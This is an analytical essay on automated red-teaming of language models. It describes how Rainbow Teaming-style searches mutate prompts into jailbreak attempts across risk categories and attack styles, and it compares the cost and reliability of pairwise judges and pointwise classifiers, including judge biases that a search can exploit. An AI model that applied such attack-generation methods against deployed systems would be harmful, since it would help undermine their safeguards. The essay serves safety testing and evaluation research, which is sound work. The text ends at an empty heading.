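# Scoring attacks in automated red-teaming: the cost of pairwise language-model judges and the cheaper alternatives

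## What the fitness function does in an automated red-teaming search

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find its weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The attack is a prompt or a whole conversation, and it succeeds if the model gives a response that safety training should have prevented, such as help with planning a crime. Human testers did this work first and still do it, but it is slow and costly, and *FERRET* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) notes that they may not find everything. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the attacks. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) traces the idea to a 2022 system by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which one model wrote test prompts and a classifier flagged the replies that failed. It calls automated red-teaming the standard approach today, and *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the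 main way safety teams stress-test large models before release. Google's *Responsibility & Safety* page says that an internal team constantly attacks the company's Gemini models this way.

Jao and Lampinen argue that testers need to explore rather than run a fixed list of bad requests, because behaviours such as sycophancy and strategic deception tend to appear only in particular contexts, often several turns into a conversation. But an attacking model that can write anything tends to repeat known attacks or produce novel ones that do not work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, a post from the GPT-4 Turbo era, describes both problems.

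An automated red-teaming search tries many candidate attacks, keeps the better ones, and alters those to make new candidates. The fitness function is the rule that decides which candidates to keep. Without it, the search could not use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones.

Selection can also make attacks more repetitive. A search that maximises a single harmfulness score can settle on one effective family of attacks and keep choosing it, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Rewordings of the same attack expose the same weakness, so researchers are interested in searches that reward harmfulness and also force attacks to differ.

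### One iteration of the search

The best-known method of this kind is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015 for evolutionary search in general. It stores its results in a grid, called the archive, with one cell for each combination of features the user cares about. Each solution $x$ has a fitness $f(x)$ and a descriptor $d(x)$, which determines its cell. For each cell $z$, the method looks for the solution with the highest $f(x)$ among those with $d(x) = z$, and keeps the best one found so far, called the cell's elite.

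*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this to prompts. Its archive for safety testing has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories (such as fraud and scams, self-harm, and cybercrime) and ten attack styles (such as role play, misspellings, and emotional manipulation). One model, the mutator, rewrites existing prompts into new ones to attack another model, the target. The main experiments used target models from 2023 and 2024, with a version of Meta's Llama 2 70B as the mutator.

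An iteration begins with a parent, which the search draws uniformly at random from the archive. Say it draws the elite for criminal planning in the role-play style. It then chooses a different cell for the new prompt to aim at, say fraud and scams with misspellings. This second draw is not uniform: it favours cells whose present elite is weak, so that the search does not waste effort where it already has a good attack. Pala and colleagues, who built on Rainbow Teaming, write their version of the rule as

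$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((1-F_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{k,l}\exp\left((1-F_{kl})/T\right)}$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the score, between 0 and 1, of the elite for risk category $i$ and attack style $j$, and $T$ is a temperature that controls how strong the preference is. With $T$ at 0.5, a cell whose elite scores 0.1 is about five times as likely to come up as a cell whose elite scores 0.9. At $T = 0.1$ it is about 3,000 times as likely, and the search works on almost nothing but its weakest cells.

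Next the mutator rewrites the parent twice, once to change the risk category and once to change the style, to produce a candidate. Ordinary MAP-Elites makes a new solution first and then works out which cell it belongs in. Here the cell is chosen before the prompt is written, so the search doesn't need a classifier to place the candidate, but it relies on the mutator to write a prompt that fits the cell. When Pala and colleagues ran the method with a smaller mutator, many attacks did not match their risk category, so they added a filter to catch them.

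At this point, Rainbow Teaming also filters out candidates that copy their parent too closely, which removed about 24% of candidates. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned the filter off, the share of successful prompts in the archive rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Scoring the archives on success alone would therefore have ranked the less useful one higher.

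The search sends each candidate that survives the filter to the target, which produces a response. The scoring step then compares the candidate with the elite of the cell it was aimed at (here, fraud and scams with misspellings), not with its parent, which stays where it was. If the candidate does better than the elite, it replaces it in the cell. Otherwise, the search discards the candidate. If the cell is empty, the candidate fills it without a comparison.

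The loop then repeats, and any elite can become the next parent. An attack that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another, and the archive lets the search reuse such attacks. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, two simplified versions did worse, one that ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cell. Reuse also spreads mistakes, because a bad candidate selected by the fitness function occupies one cell and can become a parent for prompts in the other 99.

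Most of the Rainbow Teaming experiments handled prompts in batches of 16, and a typical run lasted 2,000 iterations, which gives as many as 32,000 candidates for the archive's 100 places. No person reads them all, so the finished archive depends heavily on which candidates the fitness function selects.

### A winner, a yes or no, or a number

Suppose the target's response to the elite in the fraud cell, response A, is a one-line refusal. Its response to the new candidate, response B, starts as a refusal but then describes in general terms how such frauds work, with nothing a reader could act on. Both responses and the results below are invented.

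| Scorer | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge | loses | wins |
| Yes-or-no score: is it unsafe? | no | no |
| Graded score from 1 to 5 | 1 | 3 |

A pairwise judge is a language model that compares two responses and outputs only which one is more harmful. A pointwise score is a number assigned to one response without comparing it to any other. The simplest pointwise score is yes or no, so a near miss and a plain refusal get the same score because neither is a successful attack. A graded score has more than two levels, so it can separate them.

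Under the yes-or-no score, the two responses tie, so B does not replace A and the search loses whatever the candidate got right. Under either the judge or the graded score, B replaces A. These two methods differ when a third response, C, arrives. The search already has a graded score for B, so it only needs to score C and compare the two numbers. The judge's verdict that B beat A doesn't show whether C beats B, so the judge has to process B again along with C.

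A win in a comparison also does not mean that the attack worked. Samvelyan and colleagues instructed their judge to pick the more harmful of two responses and did not allow a draw, so one response would win even if both were refusals. A cell can therefore hold an attack that failed but beat other failed attacks. They still preferred comparison, mainly because they expected it to agree better with human opinion and to leave room for improvement once every attack succeeds.

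The case for graded scores is strongest where attacks rarely succeed. Qiao and colleagues, who search over plans for whole conversations, argue that a yes-or-no result can't guide evolution because it doesn't distinguish a plan that draws partial compliance at the fourth turn and then fails from one that meets refusal at every turn. Their judge rates each response on a five-point rubric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They try each plan three times and record the fraction of trials that ended in a violation and the highest severity reached at any turn. A plan that came close but never succeeded scores 0 on the first measure and above 0 on the second, so it ranks above a plan that got nowhere.

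A safety classifier offers another kind of graded score, the probability it assigns to the label "unsafe". *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) uses this probability as its fitness function and admits any candidate that scores above 0.6. The probability measures how confident the classifier is that a response breaks the rules, which is not quite the same as how bad the response is. A mild but unmistakable violation could well score higher than a serious one that is ambiguously worded.

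### Three uses for a score

Scoring does three different jobs in a search like this. It decides what enters the archive, it decides where to search next, and at the end it supplies the result that the developer reports. The jobs are easy to run together, because a single number could serve for all of them. It need not, and in Rainbow Teaming it does not. There a pairwise judge controls entry to the archive. The choice of which cell to work on depends on the unsafe probability from Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. For the published results Samvelyan and colleagues used yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4 and from Llama Guard. (Confusingly, they attach the word "fitness" to the Llama Guard probability, although the judge decides which prompts survive and is the fitness function in the ordinary sense.)

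An in-loop scorer is anything that steers the search. A held-out evaluator is a classifier, model or person that measures the results but never steered the search. GPT-4 was a held-out evaluator for Rainbow Teaming. Llama Guard was not entirely one, because it was used to help choose the cells, though not to admit prompts.

Red-teaming papers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a stated evaluator counts as successful. Two parts of that definition vary between papers, and the first is what counts as an attack. Samvelyan and colleagues count the prompts in the finished archive, so their ASR of about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B, a 2023 model, means that about 92 of the 100 cells ended up with a prompt that worked. It doesn't measure how many of the thousands of discarded candidates would have worked. Qiao and colleagues instead report the share of 159 harmful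 behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark, for which the search drew a response with the top score on the rubric, so the two rates aren't comparable.

The attack success rate (ASR) can also vary greatly with the evaluator, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Samvelyan and colleagues had the same 100 prompts and responses rated three ways, and the ASR was 66% by GPT-4, 77% by Llama Guard and 70% by four human annotators. Pala and colleagues found a much wider gap when they ran Rainbow Teaming, with their smaller mutator, against Llama 2-chat 7B. One archive had an ASR of 49% by Llama Guard 2 and 92% by GPT-4. Much of this gap comes from different definitions of success. The GPT-4 figure includes any unsafe response, while the Llama Guard 2 figure includes only responses that violated the particular risk category of the cell.

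### From prompts to conversations

Several systems that came after Rainbow Teaming (2024) keep the archive but change the scoring. Ferret, which Pala and colleagues posted as a preprint in August 2024 and published in November 2025, generates several candidates per iteration and tries four ways of ranking them. (The multi-turn framework in *FERRET* (2026) is unrelated.) RainbowPlus (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell and replaces the judge with a classifier probability. *RedTWIZ* (2025) applies the 10 by 10 archive to conversations, each with a score from 0 to 1. EvoFlint and Value Probes, both from 2026, also search over conversations. Value Probes has no archive; it keeps a few conversations going and drops the least promising branches at every turn.

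These systems divide the three jobs quite differently:

| System | What to keep | Where to search next | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | pairwise judge | Llama Guard probability | GPT-4 and Llama Guard |
| Ferret | any of four scorers | Llama Guard 2 probability | Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 |
| RainbowPlus | probability from Llama Guard 3 (1B) | random choice, no score | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
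| EvoFlint | GPT-4o rubric, plus a measure of novelty | equal number of candidates per risk category | GPT-4o with the same rubric |
| Value Probes | a probe of the target's activations, or a Claude Opus 4.8 judge | the same scorer, since the search extends every branch it keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge |

EvoFlint uses the same judge to guide the search and to score the reported results, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how much their results depend on the choice of judge. RainbowPlus uses a different model to score the reported results, but it is a larger model from the same family as the one that scores attacks during the search, and may well share its blind spots.

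The Value Probes experiments also include a control that most of this literature lacks, the same search with no scorer. Jao and Lampinen kept four conversations going at a time. At every turn, an auditor model proposed two continuations for each, and four of the resulting eight were kept. In the control, those four were picked at random. Against Google's Gemma 3 models, random picking beat Petri, a widely used auditing tool, by 0.15 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the same token budget. Ranking the branches with a probe added another 0.06 to 0.10, so the scorer helped less than the breadth of the search did. Keeping four branches out of eight is mild selection, though. In a Rainbow Teaming archive, hundreds of candidates may compete for a single cell, so the scorer could account for a much larger share of the improvement there.

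## Counting what a pairwise judge costs

In Rainbow Teaming, the judge that selects attacks uses more model calls than any other component. Samvelyan and colleagues count model calls because prices and running times depend on the hardware. Each iteration takes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge. Over 2,000 iterations, that comes to 14,000 calls, 8,000 of them to the judge.

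Each judging call handles a batch, usually of 16 prompts, so the 8,000 calls produce up to 128,000 verdicts. The settings listed for the safety experiments give a batch of 32, which would double that figure. The similarity filter lowers the number of verdicts somewhat, but each candidate it rejects has still used two mutator calls.

The count leaves out the scoring by Llama Guard and GPT-4. Neither adds much, since most candidates never enter the archive and the final rating covers only 100 prompts. The search doesn't call the target again for the elite, because it stores the elite's response along with the prompt.

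Samvelyan and colleagues hoped that better models would one day judge accurately in a single call. The loop would then take four calls instead of seven, and the whole run 8,000 instead of 14,000. Even if the judge needed no calls, the run would still need 6,000 to write prompts and answer them. By this count, replacing the judge can reduce the total number of calls by a factor of at most about 2.3.

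### Why one comparison takes four calls

The four judge calls all compare the same two responses. Language models that compare texts often favour the first or the second because of its position, a tendency known as position bias. To offset it, Samvelyan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders, twice per order, and take a majority vote. The judge is still biased, but swapping the order makes the bias cancel out. If a judge always picks the first response, its votes split two against two, and the four calls don't establish which response is worse.

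Asking twice in the same order averages out randomness in the judge's output, so it helps only if the output varies. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with the sampling temperature at zero, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable. One of them, the small model Qwen 3 8B, gave almost exactly the same verdicts from run to run but had the worst position bias of the group. The share of its verdicts that favored the first-placed response was 19 percentage points away from 50%. With a judge like that, repeating the question in the same order adds almost nothing and swapping the order is essential, so two calls are enough instead of four. Microsoft's *Grader*, the documentation for a current evaluation tool, describes running each pairwise comparison twice, once in each order, and still lists the cost as "high".

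A search can also drop the swap if its judge has little position bias. Norman and colleagues measured almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.2 points) or Claude Opus 4.6 (0.4 points), but 8 points in GPT-5.4 and 9 in DeepSeek V3.2, so even a recent model may still need the swap.

A low average can also mislead, because errors in favour of the first position cancel errors in favour of the second. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the verdict, avoids this problem. Norman and colleagues measured it for 16 judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat answers, and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder items with objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. Most comparisons late in a red-teaming search are probably hard too, because the elite and the candidate are both strong attacks.

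Choosing a smaller judge to save money can make it more necessary to judge each pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports tests of three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Reversing the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

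Position bias also depends on the material being judged. In *BayesJudge* (2026), an analysis of judges on the summarisation dataset SummEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever response came second. Of the 908 pairs on which order affected its verdict, it chose the second response in both orders for 794 and the first response in both orders for one. Norman and colleagues had found only a mild bias in the same model on MT-Bench. None of these tests used harmful responses, so a team that wants to stop swapping would do well to measure the flip rate on a few hundred pairs from its own search.

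### From calls to tokens

A call to a large model with two long responses in its prompt takes more compute than a call to a small model with one. The compute needed to process a text is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (word fragments) times the number of parameters in the model. Generating the output adds little, because Rainbow Teaming's judge writes only the number of the worse response.

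Let the instructions be $I$ tokens long and each response $R$ tokens. A comparison reads $I + 2R$ tokens and a pointwise score reads $I + R$, so four comparisons read

$$\frac{4(I+2R)}{I+R}$$

times as much as one score. The ratio is close to 4 when responses are very short and approaches 8 as they grow.

Suppose, for illustration, that $I$ is 300 and $R$ is 400. One comparison then takes 1,100 input tokens, four take 4,400, and one score takes 700, so four comparisons take about 6.3 times as many tokens as one score. Suppose also that the judge has 70 billion parameters, like the one in Rainbow Teaming, and that the alternative is a safety classifier with 1 billion, like the one that steers RainbowPlus. The last column gives the computation relative to a single score from the classifier.

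| Method | Tokens read per candidate | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|
| 70B judge, four comparisons | 4,400 | 440 |
| 70B judge, one comparison in each order | 2,200 | 220 |
| 70B judge, one comparison | 1,100 | 110 |
| 70B model, one score | 700 | 70 |
| 1B classifier, one score | 700 | 1 |

Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from model size, not from comparing. Model size accounts for a factor of 70, and the number and length of the calls account for a factor of 6.3. A team that keeps its 70B model and only switches from one comparison to one score saves 36%. A 1B pairwise judge would also give the 70-fold reduction, but small judges are inconsistent, so it may not be good enough.

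The table also counts every call as if the model processed the whole prompt from scratch. Many servers can cache text they have already processed. The two calls in the same order have identical prompts, so with caching the second takes almost no extra compute, and four comparisons take little more than two.

The dollar costs are smaller than one might expect from the ratios. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices per million input tokens of $0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.20 for Qwen 3 8B. Judging 32,000 candidates four times each at the assumed lengths takes about 141 million input tokens, which costs about $127 with the Llama model and about $704 with Opus. Scoring each candidate once with the Qwen model would cost about $4.50.

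For a single run, $127 is a weak reason to give up comparisons if they select better attacks, but the cost adds up over repeated runs. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives to build one set of safety training data. At these prices, judging that many would cost about $1,900 with Llama and $10,600 with Opus. Asking the judge to reason in writing before each verdict would add the cost of output tokens, which providers usually price well above input tokens.

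### Waiting for the elite

A search can send its four judge calls at the same time, so they use more hardware but need not take four times as long. The delay in a pairwise scheme comes from the archive, because each new attack must be compared with the current elite of its cell, and that elite may be about to change.

Suppose two candidates in the same batch both aim at the cell for fraud with misspellings, and the judge prefers each of them to the elite. Only one can take the cell, so the search needs a further comparison between the two, and the need for it becomes clear only after the first results are in. With pointwise scores, any machine can score a response as soon as the target has produced it, without access to the archive. The search then keeps whichever of the two candidates and the elite has the highest score.

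Such collisions are common. If a batch of 16 candidates falls uniformly at random on 100 cells, the chance that at least two share a cell is about 72%. Rainbow Teaming favours cells with weak elites, which raises the chance. A search could tolerate a slightly outdated elite and settle the conflict afterwards, so collisions are manageable, but they become a bigger problem with larger batches and more machines working in parallel.

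### Does the cost grow with the square of the archive?

In the comparisons so far, a pairwise judge needs a fixed multiple of the computation that scoring needs per candidate, however long the search runs. Dang and colleagues prove a stronger result for archives like RainbowPlus's, which hold many prompts per cell. The computation needed to fill such an archive grows as $M^2N$ with pairwise comparison and as $MN$ with scoring, where $N$ is the number of cells and $M$ is the number of prompts added to each.

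The pairwise side of the proof is a modified Rainbow Teaming that can hold several prompts per cell. It produces one candidate at a time and admits it only if the judge prefers it to every prompt already in the cell. Each cell starts with one prompt, the search always works on a cell that has the fewest, and, as a simplifying assumption, every candidate succeeds. In the first round each of the $N$ cells gains a prompt at the price of one comparison. In the second round each newcomer faces two stored prompts, in the third round three, and so on up to $M$. The total is

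$$N(1 + 2 + \dots + M) = N\,\frac{M(M+1)}{2}.$$

A classifier scores each candidate once, whatever the cell contains, so adding $M$ prompts to each of $N$ cells takes $MN$ scorings. For 100 cells with 20 prompts added to each, the pairwise judge makes 21,000 comparisons, while the classifier makes 2,000 scorings. The ratio of comparisons to scorings is $(M+1)/2$, so doubling the number of prompts per cell roughly doubles it.

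The arithmetic is right, but it describes a hypothetical system. The original Rainbow Teaming keeps one elite per cell and makes one comparison per candidate, so 2,000 candidates need 2,000 comparisons. It judges each pair four times, which multiplies the number of judge calls by four however long the search runs. The running times that Dang and colleagues report don't test the theorem either, because they come from comparisons with the original version, which keeps one elite per cell.

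Even in an archive with many prompts per cell, the admission rule requires more comparisons than necessary. Every stored prompt had to beat all of its predecessors, so the latest arrival is also the strongest. If the judge is transitive (preferring C to B and B to A means it also prefers C to A), a candidate that beats the latest arrival would beat all the others too. One comparison is then enough, and the total falls to $MN$. Real judges sometimes violate transitivity, but in that case the quadratic term comes from checking an unreliable judge against itself and has little to do with comparison itself.

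| Rule for adding 20 prompts to each of 100 cells | Verdicts or scores | Model calls with four per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer must beat every stored prompt | 21,000 | 84,000 |
| Newcomer must beat the best stored prompt | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Newcomer must score above a threshold | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last column accounts for position swapping, which the theorem leaves out by counting each comparison as a single operation. Including it would strengthen the theorem's case. Overall, the table shows that scoring needs a quarter of the calls of a sensible pairwise rule, and that the number of calls grows quadratically only under a wasteful pairwise rule.

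The rules also differ in what they select. The pairwise rule admits a prompt only if it beats the best one already in its cell, whereas RainbowPlus's fixed threshold also admits candidates weaker than everything there. The closest pairwise equivalent of a threshold would be to compare every candidate with one fixed reference response and admit the winners. That again takes $MN$ comparisons, and it doesn't need a transitive judge.

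The proof also counts operations unevenly. For RainbowPlus, it counts both generating and scoring each candidate, which gives $2MN$ operations. For the pairwise system, it counts only comparisons, although those candidates must also be generated. It doesn't count the target's responses separately for either system. If we include one generation and one target response per candidate for both, the example becomes 25,000 operations for the pairwise system and 6,000 for RainbowPlus, so RainbowPlus's advantage drops from 10.5 times to about 4.2. The quadratic term would still dominate for large $M$, but the shared operations matter a good deal at the archive sizes people actually use.

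The theorem does show, more narrowly, that a designer who wants to keep many prompts per cell can't simply compare each new prompt with every other prompt in the cell. With scores, adding a prompt to a crowded cell takes no more work than adding one to an empty cell.

### When the judge is the largest item, and when it is not

How much compute time a faster scorer saves depends on the rest of the loop. If judging takes $J$ per candidate and everything else takes $G$, removing the judge cuts the search's compute time by a factor of $(G+J)/G$. Rainbow Teaming is a favourable case because its main targets were small models, its judge had 70 billion parameters, and its responses were short. Its call count may still exaggerate the judge's share of compute time, because the judge processes a lot of text but generates almost none, whereas the mutator and the target generate their output token by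 token, which is slower.

Judging can also take up most of the compute without any pairwise comparison. Jao and Lampinen count 96 target replies in each of their audits. When Claude Opus 4.8 ranks the branches, it gives each new reply a pointwise forecast of how strongly the target will show the behaviour in later turns. The search takes the median of three forecasts per reply, which adds 288 judge calls. Longer conversations add to the computation because the judge reads the whole transcript on each call. Over 12 turns, with eight candidates per turn and three calls per candidate, it reads 1,872 exchanges, unless the server caches the earlier turns. Jao and Lampinen point out that this computation limits how many branches an audit can explore.

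Reserved GPUs are charged by time, however little they are used. *AgenticRed* (2026), which describes a search that evolves whole red-teaming systems, gives the costs of a five-day run that used a 13-billion-parameter classifier as its judge. The attacking model, the target and the classifier each had their own GPU and used 120 GPU-hours, for a total of $500 to $1,000. The equal hours show only that the GPUs were reserved for the same length of time, and the classifier may have done less computing than the other two models. In a set-up like this, a scorer that needs less computing saves very little money unless it is small enough to share a GPU with another model.

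When the target is an agent, running it usually becomes the main expense. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and it rereads its growing history at each step. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one large evaluation, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 per run. A single pass of a frontier model through GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, can cost $2,829. These were capability tests, but an attack on an agent has to run the agent too. If the judge reads only the agent's final answer, four comparisons at the lengths assumed earlier cost about 2 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, so removing them would save around 1% of the total cost.

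Judging costs more if the judge has to read everything the agent did. If each transcript is 50,000 tokens long, the judge reads about 400,000 tokens over four comparisons. That costs $2.00 at the Opus price, slightly more than the average agent run. One pointwise score from the same model would cost 25 cents.

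## What a comparison tells the search and what a score tells it

A pairwise verdict takes more computation than a score and gives less information. Suppose the elite's response deserves a harm rating of 0.10 and the candidate's deserves 0.12. The verdict is that the candidate wins, and it would be the same if the ratings were 0.10 and 0.95, or 0.90 and 0.95. But in the first case the search has replaced one refusal with another, in the second it has found its first working attack, and in the third it has slightly improved an attack that already worked.

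Win counts also can't be used to compare cells. An elite that has beaten twelve challengers in the fraud cell isn't necessarily stronger than one that has beaten two in the self-harm cell, because the challengers were different. Yet the search has to compare cells to find the weakest ones, and the developer has to know whether each attack worked to report a success rate. Pairwise verdicts alone don't provide either kind of information, so Rainbow Teaming has to run a classifier alongside its judge.

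The judge's instructions further limit the information a comparison provides. Samvelyan and colleagues show the judge the two responses without the prompts that produced them and ask which is more unethical, illegal or dangerous. The instructions don't mention the cell's risk category, but they list offensive language as an aggravating factor, so a response in the fraud cell could win because it is abusive, even if it gives no help with fraud.

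### The score that Rainbow Teaming already has

Rainbow Teaming already stores a Llama Guard probability for every elite and uses it to help choose cells, but does not use it to decide whether a candidate should replace the elite.

The two scorers can therefore conflict. Suppose an elite has a stored score of 0.9, and the judge prefers a candidate that Llama Guard scores at 0.3. The candidate replaces the elite, the cell's stored score falls to 0.3, and the search sends more candidates to that cell because its score is now low. Either the judge has discarded a good attack, if Llama Guard is right, or the search is putting extra effort into a cell that has just improved, if the judge is right.

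Using the score for both decisions would take little compute. The search would run Llama Guard on every candidate instead of only on the winners, and would no longer need four calls to a 70-billion-parameter judge.

Samvelyan and colleagues keep the pairwise judge because it agrees more closely with people and leaves room for improvement. They expect the closer agreement to matter most when a search is optimising against the scorer and may learn to exploit it. The judge leaves room for improvement because it compares attacks instead of scoring them on a fixed scale, which has a maximum.

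### At the top of the scale

A fixed maximum can lead to saturation, where candidates reach the top of the scale and their scores no longer distinguish them. If one response outlines a crime and another gives a complete plan, a classifier may assign both a probability of 1.0. Even before scores reach the maximum, small differences can be misleading. Only a candidate scoring above 0.98 can replace an elite at 0.98, and the higher score may mean only that the classifier is slightly more certain.

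To test the two rules, Samvelyan and colleagues ran two versions of the search against Llama 2-chat 7B. One used the judge as usual, and the other instead replaced an elite whenever the candidate had a higher Llama Guard probability. Both started from an existing dataset of adversarial prompts and used slightly different mutator instructions from the main experiments, so their success rates aren't comparable with the 92% reported there.

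The scored version had a higher success rate than the judged version by Llama Guard's measure, but a lower one by that of GPT-4, which had guided neither search. Its prompts also looked worse when the researchers read them. Its Llama Guard scores soon reached 1.0, and its archive rarely changed after that, whereas the judged version's archive kept changing even when it was full of successful prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting, in which the search found prompts that Llama Guard rated highly but GPT-4 did not.

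This is good evidence against using the 2023 version of Llama Guard as the only scorer, but weaker evidence against scores in general, because the experiment changed the model along with the format. The judge had 70 billion parameters and Llama Guard had 7 billion. A cleaner test would have used the same 70B model for both formats, comparing responses in one run and rating them one at a time in the other. The scored version also used Llama Guard to choose both cells and elites, so no second model could correct its mistakes.

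Part of the reversal may also come from Llama Guard's narrower definition of success. The judge and GPT-4 both ignore risk categories, so GPT-4 would count harmful responses in the judged archive as successes even if they belonged in another cell. With one target and one classifier, the experiment can show that a scored search may fail in this way, but not how often. Pala and colleagues later tried a wider range of scorers, including a trained reward model.

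The steady updates in the judged archive are also ambiguous, because the judge has to pick a winner and will sometimes replace an elite with a response that is no more harmful. A full run produces up to 320 candidates per cell. Suppose all 320 responses in a cell are equally harmful, each of the judge's four votes is a coin flip, and a candidate needs at least three votes to win. Each candidate then wins with probability 5/16, so the elite is replaced about 100 times without any increase in harmfulness.

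Now suppose that the responses vary in quality at random and that the judge ranks them perfectly. The $n$th candidate is the best so far with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of replacements is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{320} \approx 5.3.$$

A working search improves its candidates as it goes, so it should make more replacements than that. But frequent replacements late in a run could come from inconsistent verdicts from the judge as easily as from progress.

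Violations of transitivity can have the same effect, because a prompt similar to a former elite can appear later and win the cell back. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found such violations for ordinary chat answers in 7.6% of samples with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 10.8% with Llama 3 8B.

### Do comparisons agree better with people?

Samvelyan and colleagues cite *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) for the claim about human agreement. In that study, GPT-4 judged chat answers in both formats. Its comparisons matched the votes of human experts 66% of the time, and its single-answer grades matched them about 60%. Those figures count a tie as a third possible outcome, and the grades produced more ties. When GPT-4 and the human both named a winner, they agreed about 85% of the time in either format.

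Zheng and colleagues also say that their study concentrates on helpfulness and largely neglects safety. Their judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude, whereas Rainbow Teaming's was a version of Llama 2. The study is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 ranks harmful responses better by comparing them than by scoring them separately.

Samvelyan and colleagues have some evidence in favour of scoring harm one response at a time. Four annotators, GPT-4 and Llama Guard all rated the same 100 responses. The annotators agreed with one another 83% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, so both models came close to human consistency. But a yes-or-no label doesn't rank two successful attacks, and this check did not include the pairwise judge.

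Later studies disagree, partly because they use different material. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested models of that period on MT-Bench and on LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset in which one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction.

| Judge | Dataset | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 69% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | MT-Bench | 67% | 62% |
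| GPT-4o | LLMBar-Adversarial | 86% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | LLMBar-Adversarial | 68% | 78% |

The percentages show how often the judge agreed with human preferences. Comparing worked better than scoring on ordinary answers and worse on deceptive ones, but the two scoring rows come from different methods. On MT-Bench, the judge gave each answer a plain score, so two answers could tie. On LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, which gives finer values. Coarse scores may therefore explain some of the weakness of scoring on MT-Bench.

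They also read the explanations behind 100 wrong comparisons. In 64, the model correctly described the weaknesses of the poor answer but still reached the wrong verdict. When they had GPT-4o mini analyse each answer separately before comparing the two, its accuracy rose from 68% to 78% on the deceptive answers but fell from 67% to 64% on MT-Bench. A red-teaming search could store and reuse the analysis of the elite, so the separate analyses would add about one call per candidate.

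Deceptive answers matter here because a search can produce them by selection. Tripathi and colleagues measured how much style alone affects comparisons and scores. They had a model rewrite the losing answer in each of a set of MT-Bench pairs to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts, then judged the pair again. Across four open-weight judges, the rewrite changed about 35% of the preferences when the judges compared the two answers and 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

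Some of that robustness could be insensitivity, because a scorer that seldom separates two answers is hard to sway. When both answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, the scores tied 85% to 93% of the time and the comparisons only 2% to 7%. But insensitivity can't explain the results for pairs in which one answer broke the instructions, which Tripathi and colleagues also tested. After an assertive rewrite of the worse answer, the scores still identified the better one about as often as before, while the comparisons became much less accurate.

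Attack styles such as role play and technical language change the tone of the target's response, and hundreds of rounds of selection will favour any tone that tends to win comparisons. Comparison may therefore offer less protection against overfitting than Samvelyan and colleagues hoped.

Other recent work favours comparing responses. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, reports that judges were more accurate when they saw two responses together than when they saw one, by up to 18% at picking the preferred response. The judges had a detailed grading rubric, and adding worked examples to the single-response prompt did not close the gap. A second response seems to give the judge a point of reference that a rubric doesn't fully replace. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as more stable and closer to human judgment, but lists order effects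 and preference cycles as known problems.

Scores from recent models can be inaccurate in absolute terms. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models mark high-school mathematics answers against a rubric. GPT-5.2 gave exactly the same mark as the expert on 34% of student answers and 52% of answers written by language models, whereas two human markers agreed on 82% of a sample of student answers. A search can work without exact marks, because a scorer that always gives two points too many still ranks the responses correctly.

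A verdict also may not reflect a real difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority. A majority needed 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote result with 95% probability, while Rainbow Teaming uses four. When the same models scored each answer on its own, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for one model and 0.36 for the other.

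Yagubyan concludes that forced comparisons exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. Saturation is another possible explanation, because average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 left little room to show that one answer was better.

### Choosing between similar responses

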